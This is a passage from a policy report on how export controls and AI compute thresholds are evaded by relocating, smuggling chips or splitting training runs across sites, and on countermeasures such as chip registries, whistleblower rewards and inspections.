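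The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts using them for a Chinese-owned customer above the limit needs permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The United States can't close a data centre in Malaysia, but it can threaten to restrict the operator's supply of new chips. That threat is weaker if the operator already has all the chips it needs.

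To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only approved entities.

The rule leaves at least two large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it excludes computing that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. How much of that business needs a licence will depend on how strictly BIS interprets and checks the exclusion.

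Lawyers also disagree with BIS about whether such renting was already prohibited. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now claims its rules have prohibited it since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations. Chinese developers probably thought they were acting legally, so their move abroad is poor evidence of how many would have broken a clear ban.

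The tighter policy has already stopped some planned capacity. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without action. The companies had to apply because chips for a Chinese-owned company need a licence even if it operates outside China, as BIS explained in guidance in May 2026. The 1.12 million chips would have roughly doubled China's rented compute.

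Host governments can also make relocation riskier. In late November the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it suspects of diverting chips, on its trade blacklist along with six related entities. Malaysia then had its data centre operators notified not to host or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). In the worked example, dispersal became more attractive than relocation once the developer's chance of being stopped abroad exceeded about 19%. A Chinese company planning a large rented cluster in Johor may well face a higher risk than that now, though it could still look for another country.

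ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, the rule will have delayed the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month for every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that it stops. Stopping half would therefore delay that growth by five or six months. The delay in models would probably be shorter, because developers can learn from existing ones.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models a broader crackdown that also covers smuggling and legal H200 sales. It finds that US compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. If the US total were the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have lost half their compute without replacing it. The estimate assumes that enforcement succeeds, so it can't show whether it would. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many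 chips China can make.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling keeps training in China and changes how developers get their chips. The best estimate of its scale comes from Epoch AI. Cases in indictments and investigative reporting add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself. Epoch AI treats this as close to a minimum because many shipments go undetected. Its central estimate is the 660,000 mentioned earlier.

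Trade records provide a partial check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If an H100-equivalent cost $40,000 including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 80,000 of them. That is only an eighth of Epoch AI's central estimate, so most of the chips would have had to come by other routes. Two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

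In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three likely routes. The report covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips.

University purchases may spread chips over many small sites, but there's no sign that the universities combine them to train one model. Other smuggled chips have ended up at a Shanghai data centre that local media described as designed for up to 800,000 servers. Bloomberg found evidence of them in loan documents for equipment there. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that one company offered a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips as collateral for a $14 million loan. Filings from another company listed groups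 of 22 and 52 servers at the same site, according to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*. Buying in small lots may help smugglers avoid attention, but the users still had reason to bring the chips together.

The loan documents are also the kind of financial record that could expose a covert training project. Bloomberg identified the rack's manufacturer by entering its serial number into a public warranty database. Finding this evidence required neither a satellite image nor a visit to the site, but it became public only after the equipment was in place.

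Some developers avoided the controls by acting early. Jacobs reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans. Criminologists would call this displacement in time. DeepSeek may also have used smuggled chips. The Information reported that it used thousands of chips that suppliers had dismantled abroad and brought into China, according to an AFP report relayed in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Nvidia called claims of such smuggling "far-fetched", and DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment.

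### How much would have moved anyway

The timing suggests that US controls caused much of the move abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. James Chai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, attributes the huge scale of data centre construction in South-East Asia to Chinese demand. Enikos also describes a Malaysian construction project of more than 80 hectares where a Chinese company plans to use Nvidia chips.

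Since early 2026, however, Chinese policy has also pushed training overseas. A January rule in the Federal Register let exporters apply to sell H200 chips to China, provided they shipped no more than half as much of a product there as to US customers. Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. According to AI Central, a commentator's newsletter, China also told customs officers to block the H200 and told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. By April, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Lifting the US controls would therefore not have brought all the training back to China.

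Alibaba and ByteDance also have customers throughout Asia and would have wanted some data centres there even without export controls. Johor's relatively cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables also attract American companies. The new US rule may help to separate these causes. If Chinese tenants leave and American companies take over their buildings, export controls will have affected who used Johor's data centres more than how much operators built there.

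No one can calculate a reliable displacement rate for export controls without knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if the controls had not existed. Adding IFP's figure for rented compute to Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. These two routes replaced about a third of the lost compute if the controls kept 5 million H100-equivalents out of China's legal market, and more than half if they kept out only 3 million. Neither calculation includes the domestic chips that China may have developed faster because of the controls.

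### Singapore, Johor and other limits on construction

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the electricity and land they need, and since 2022 it has allowed only limited growth. It has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Neighbouring Malaysia has 117 approved projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. Only 55 were operating in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

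The average facility in Singapore has about 23 megawatts of power, while the average Malaysian project would need up to 200. The comparison is imperfect because many of the Malaysian projects may never reach full size. But it is evidence against dispersal, since the companies that went to Malaysia could build far larger sites than those in Singapore.

Singapore's halt probably sent some projects to Johor, but it is hard to say how many. US chip controls began three years after the halt, shortly before the whole industry expanded rapidly, so a data centre in Johor could have been built for several reasons. Ordinary data centres also differ from training sites in how close they need to be to users. A bank or a video service may need computers near its Singaporean users, which makes Johor an obvious substitute, but a developer training a model could go much further away.

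New limits in the United States could have a similar effect. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026, and local opposition has slowed projects elsewhere. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank told The Business Times that large American cloud companies facing restrictions at home could move some construction to Malaysia, where utilities have secured 12.3 gigawatts of supply for planned data centres. These analysts follow Malaysian builders, and their forecast isn't evidence that any project has left Texas. A company could also wait for the pause to end, build in another state or install its own generators.

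### Linking large sites for electricity

Some companies have spread training over several sites without moving abroad. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses because one site could not provide enough power quickly. Permits and regulations, including ordinary planning law, added to the difficulty, but there had been no action against AI training.

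Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska are an example of this design. Three are about 24 kilometres apart and a fourth is about 80 kilometres away. Patel and colleagues expected the sites to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026, and another three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025. High-capacity fibre could then connect the two regions. Microsoft and OpenAI planned to link larger campuses across the country.

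According to Transformer, Patel said Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. That is far more than the $410 million for cables and switches in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, presumably because Microsoft's cables also carry its ordinary cloud traffic. Microsoft would therefore have wanted many of the cables even if no one trained a model across several sites. The same is true of the buildings, where Microsoft can answer customers' queries when it isn't training models.

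The plans also haven't replaced giant sites such as Colossus 2. Companies seem to be making each site as large as the electricity supply allows and then linking the sites together.

These links would make dispersal cheaper if a government later acted against one site, because a company that already has the fibre, software and second campus has paid most of the fixed cost for other reasons. They would do little to protect a company from an order against the company itself.

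### Whether anyone has moved to small sites

No documented case shows a developer dividing a training run among small sites to escape enforcement. The developer with 300 servers in Malaysia kept them together, and the smuggled lots in Shanghai arrived at one large data centre. The volunteer networks that trained models such as Covenant-72B did disperse their chips, but not because of enforcement.

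A dispersed training run would be hard to notice, so some may have gone undetected. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. China can't legally import those chips. His analysis could reveal what hardware a developer used, but it doesn't show how many sites housed the chips.

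A simpler reason to expect few such cases so far is that Chinese developers could rent large clusters abroad, apparently within the law and without a dispersal penalty, so they had little need to try anything harder. Their choice fits the prediction that offenders make the easiest change available, but it is little evidence of what they would do if every country with suitable data centres refused them.

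The November rule brings that situation somewhat closer but doesn't create it, because Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States. They could also use domestic chips, look for operators willing to break the rule, or rent many clusters below the limit of 760 H100s. A run needing a million H100-equivalents would take more than 1,300 such clusters even if dispersal caused no loss of efficiency, and connecting them could make them count as a single cluster. A sudden increase in contracts just below the limit would be an early sign of dispersal, while large new leases in Virginia would mean Chinese developers had relocated again.

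## Which rules encourage dispersal and which follow it

The new US limit on rented chips counts linked data centres together, so a developer gains no legal advantage by splitting its chips between them. Under some other AI rules, a developer that splits its training run no longer has a duty to comply with. Where the duty remains, splitting only makes a breach harder to detect. In the worked example, dispersing over eight sites was worth 150 to the developer if it was legal and 75 if it wasn't, so the wording of a rule can double the reward for dispersal.

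### What the rules count

Four texts show the range of these rules. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. The fourth is a draft treaty that MIRI researchers wrote in 2025.

| What the rule counts | Example | Effect of splitting a run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power at one site | Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 | The duty can disappear |
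| Total compute of a run | EU AI Act, SB 53 | The duty remains, but a breach is harder to see |
| The developer's size | SB 53's revenue test | The duty remains while one company controls the sites |
| Chips | The draft treaty's register | The duty remains if the chips work together |
| The power connection | None known for AI training | The duty would disappear |

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and set no condition on where the training took place. It also required them to report large clusters, defined as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", linked at over 100 gigabits per second and capable of 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s). Both definitions were provisional, and the Department of Commerce could replace them.

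Suppose a developer had divided the million-chip run from the earlier example among 25 sites of 40,000 H100s each. No site would have counted as a large cluster, but the run would still have been about 30 times the limit for models. The order also told the department to draft reporting rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. The provisional definition for those rules covered a model only if it met both tests, needing more than 10^26 operations and training on a large cluster in a single data centre. The same divided run by a foreign customer would therefore have fallen outside the definition.

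A limit on each site gives developers a reason to keep each one just below it, as Brazilian landowners did with the 25-hectare limit of the satellite alerts. Each site in this example would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to show up in satellite images, but the government would have had no right to a cluster report.

The EU's AI Act counts the compute used in the whole training run. Ansari explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model without mentioning sites. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes it as cumulative. A developer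 therefore can't get below the threshold by dividing the work among sites or into stages.

Neither law gives developers much reason to disperse, because neither bans training runs above a certain size. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its definition would matter more if a legislature used it for a ban. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures.

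SB 53 also has a revenue test, which limits its heaviest duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under the same control, so a developer can't reduce the figure by moving part of its business to a subsidiary. The test is less useful against a decentralised network, whose contributors may have no common owner, or a start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue.

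A rule based on power connections would be the easiest to escape. A hundred 10-megawatt connections could replace a single 1-gigawatt connection, and the rule would also burden factories and bitcoin mines.

### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues describe compute structuring, the division of a training run among cloud providers. The name comes from structuring in banking. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and a customer who wants to avoid the report might deposit $4,000 at each of three branches. This is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly.

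If three providers each supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model comes under SB 53, even though no provider has seen a run of that size. If the law instead required each provider to report customers who used more than 10^26 FLOP of its compute, none of them would have to report this one. Splitting training among providers would therefore avoid the reporting rule entirely, but under SB 53 it only makes a breach harder to detect.

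Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed a partial remedy, which Ansari describes. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In this example, all three providers would issue a warning at a quarter of the threshold. Someone would still have to compare the warnings from providers that might be in different countries.

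Banking law also forbids the splitting itself, and an AI law could do the same. But prosecutors would have to show why a developer had split its run, and many developers have a legitimate reason, since they can't get enough electricity at one site. Structuring is also more expensive for a developer than for a bank customer, because dividing a training run usually incurs a dispersal penalty, while dividing a deposit leaves the total unchanged.

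### A treaty written with dispersal in mind

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes limits on both training runs and chips. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and supervision for those above 10^22 FLOP. It would limit further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP.

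Countries would also have to register every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared facility. Chips form one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so a hundred small sites training one model would count as one group. The draft also forbids countries from splitting up groups to avoid registration. Even if a country's arrangement were lawful, the treaty's technical body could order it to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities.

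The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned that many. But the 16-H100 limit will affect more people as chips improve. A Rubin chip is equivalent to about nine H100s by the earlier figure, so two would exceed the limit.

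Enforcing such a low limit would be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 relatively easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Checking compliance for the smallest groups of chips the treaty covers would therefore depend on evidence other than the buildings.

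### What a breach would cost

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of MIRI, estimates that the hardware needed to exceed such thresholds on small sites would cost from millions to billions of dollars. Those costs exclude hobbyists but not large companies or states. The estimate comes from a model that extrapolates far beyond any run that developers have tested.

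Rahman also rates how well six countermeasures would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
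| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, not test results. No measure is rated high against states. The case against bandwidth caps is strong because a cap low enough to prevent dispersed training would also hurt everyone who needs a fast connection for something else.

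### Tracking chips

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a registry works at least as well against small sites as against large ones. It could also connect suspicious purchases, creating the 18% chance of exposure that was enough to eliminate the eight-site developer's expected profit in the worked example.

The registry would be more reliable if chips could prove their location. A trusted server would send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

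Rahman goes further and argues that location checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training. Timing alone seems too imprecise for that, because it could show that a chip had left the country but couldn't distinguish a registered data centre from a warehouse in the next town. Timing checks are therefore better at catching relocation abroad than dispersal, unless inspectors also visit the registered addresses. If many chips stopped responding, that would still be a useful warning.

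The main gap is chips already sold. Many of them lack the necessary security features, and manufacturers can't add these later unless the chips have suitable firmware. Untracked chips would remain useful for years, especially as newer training methods can combine different generations of hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that new production won't soon make the old stock unimportant, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total.

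Some proposals would require chips to have a licence that the authorities renew regularly. Ansari describes a version in which a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed. That would make illegal training unprofitable however many sites it used, but it would also let a foreign government disable a country's computers, so importing countries would probably refuse to buy chips on those terms. Even a simple registry could reveal trade secrets or help an oppressive government control who gets to use AI.

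Memory limits close a gap in rules that limit only chip speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below the speed limit can hold a larger model than the rule's drafters expected. Rahman recommended that the treaty also cover any site with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft now includes this limit. He estimates that with this limit an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about half again as much.

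If the same changes applied to the eight-site run in the worked example, it would have 40 sites and a dispersal penalty of 2.25. The chance of detection would rise from 15% to 55%, and the expected payoff would fall from +75 to about −200. Those sites are much larger than the ones Rahman modelled, so the numbers only illustrate how strongly extra sites can affect the decision. The limit would burden few ordinary users at first, since few have that much AI memory, but newer chips have more of it, so the limit would gradually reach smaller machines.

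### Insiders, inspectors and purchase records

Whistleblower rewards make it more likely that someone reports an illegal training run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial offences 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. By May 2026 the Senate had passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests also offering them for reports of unauthorised training.

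If rewards raised each employee's chance of reporting from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of at least one report among the 500 employees in the earlier example would rise from 39% to 78%. Rewards would also work immediately, whatever chips the developer used, and cost law-abiding companies very little.

Offering whistleblowers a share of the penalty may be a weak incentive if the developer is a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying, so a government might have to guarantee a minimum reward. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches. Legal protection also has to cover the technicians at rented sites, who usually work for someone else and would be numerous in a dispersed run. Employees of a secret state project are even harder to reach, because another government's reward is little use to someone who can't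 leave the country.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Under a treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, inspectors would need 8 to 17 years to visit 150 to 300 dispersed sites, so they would have to choose sites well and use what they learned at the first ones to identify the rest. Rahman adds that they should visit suspected sites at the same time, since some training methods can continue when one site closes.

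Inspections need no new technology, and most companies would never face one, but those that did would worry about their trade secrets. The larger gap is political, because the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. Article III of the draft treaty requires a council, initially made up of those two countries, to approve challenge inspections by consensus.

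Purchase records are most useful against private companies, whose spending investigators could audit much as they look for structured bank deposits. Rules could also require chip sellers and cloud companies to check their customers' identities and owners. This would add paperwork for many legitimate customers and miss chips that a developer bought before the checks began.

### Counting sites together and covering more countries

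The easiest remedy is to write rules that add up the compute used at all the sites working on one run. Developers could then no longer legally avoid a limit by dispersing a run. This would add little work for an honest company, which already knows how much compute its run uses.

Adding up all of one owner's sites is simpler but less accurate. Oracle and Microsoft own data centres that serve many unrelated customers, so each owner's total would combine unrelated training runs. It would also miss a developer that rented from several owners. A rule that counts by developer avoids both problems but needs information from cloud companies. Neither rule gives authorities an obvious person to hold responsible for a fully decentralised run.

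Rules that cover more countries reduce relocation. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expect the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere. Their proposed treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries that stayed outside it.

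However, a government that expanded its agreements with other countries without improving detection could lead developers to disperse training at home instead of relocating it. In the worked example, relocation was worth 120 and dispersal 75. If more countries cooperated and the risk of being stopped abroad rose from 10% to above 34%, relocation would lose money, but dispersal at home would still be worth 75. Total training would probably still fall, because some developers lack the means to disperse.

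Coverage also burdens countries that had little part in writing the rules. Ansari reports concern about American dominance and about the limited influence of countries with few AI chips. He also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own chips. Those chips would also weaken registries and purchase checks, which are easier to run while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

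### A lawful supervised route

A lawful way to train makes compliance more attractive, while the other remedies make dispersal more expensive or more dangerous. In the worked example, complying was worth 0. If the developer could instead earn 80 by training a smaller model under supervision, it would have no financial reason to disperse illegally for an expected 75.

The draft treaty offers such a route for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but on demanding terms. The developer would have to disclose its training code, give supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. It might also have to hand over copies of the model. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing. They couldn't take away data or storage devices, but a company might still hesitate to show its methods to officials from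 a rival country.

The upper limit also excludes every frontier developer's main product. DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars but, by design, none for building a more capable general model.

Volunteer networks trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, which were small enough for the supervised route. But the chips belonged to many contributors, so there was no single facility where inspectors could be present. Unless the treaty's authorities developed another form of supervision, such networks would have to bring their chips together or stop.

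A government with less strict aims could set a higher limit or ask for less information. Either change would weaken the motive to disperse. But a higher limit would allow more capable models, and inspectors with less information would be more likely to miss a dangerous one.

### The sceptics' case

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, doubts that any such rules can work. In Ansari's summary, Mueller considers AI compute "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. If he is right, developers will find another gap each time one is closed, and each new rule will affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

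The main reply is that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced chips. Governments can monitor those chips without controlling every phone and office computer, and they don't have to make evasion impossible. Ansari argues that safeguards should make evasion cost companies more than compliance, and that against states they should at least leave evidence of tampering. This reply seems convincing for the largest training runs today, though it depends on chip production staying concentrated.

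Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objects to the thresholds themselves. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer each question, although using more of it can make the model more capable. A developer could also train a large model, keep it private and use it to produce a smaller one below the threshold.

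SB 53 only partly addresses the last point. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. If the developer is large enough, it must also assess the risks of using the model internally. The smaller model may still escape the rules for frontier models. Counting all the sites together wouldn't help, because this method works equally well at a single site.

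Better algorithms strengthen the sceptics' case over time. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about seven years it would take only 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as the one from the million-chip run, and 16 unregistered H100s could perform that much computation in two years. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous and that monitoring them would be undesirable even if it were possible, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

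That answer confirms the objection of anyone who already considered a chip registry too intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the treaty's monitoring, but argue that a superintelligent AI controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more. Their argument will persuade few people who think such an AI is unlikely or far away. Counting all the sites of a single run together and protecting whistleblowers are easier to justify to those people, because neither requires the government to monitor people's computers.
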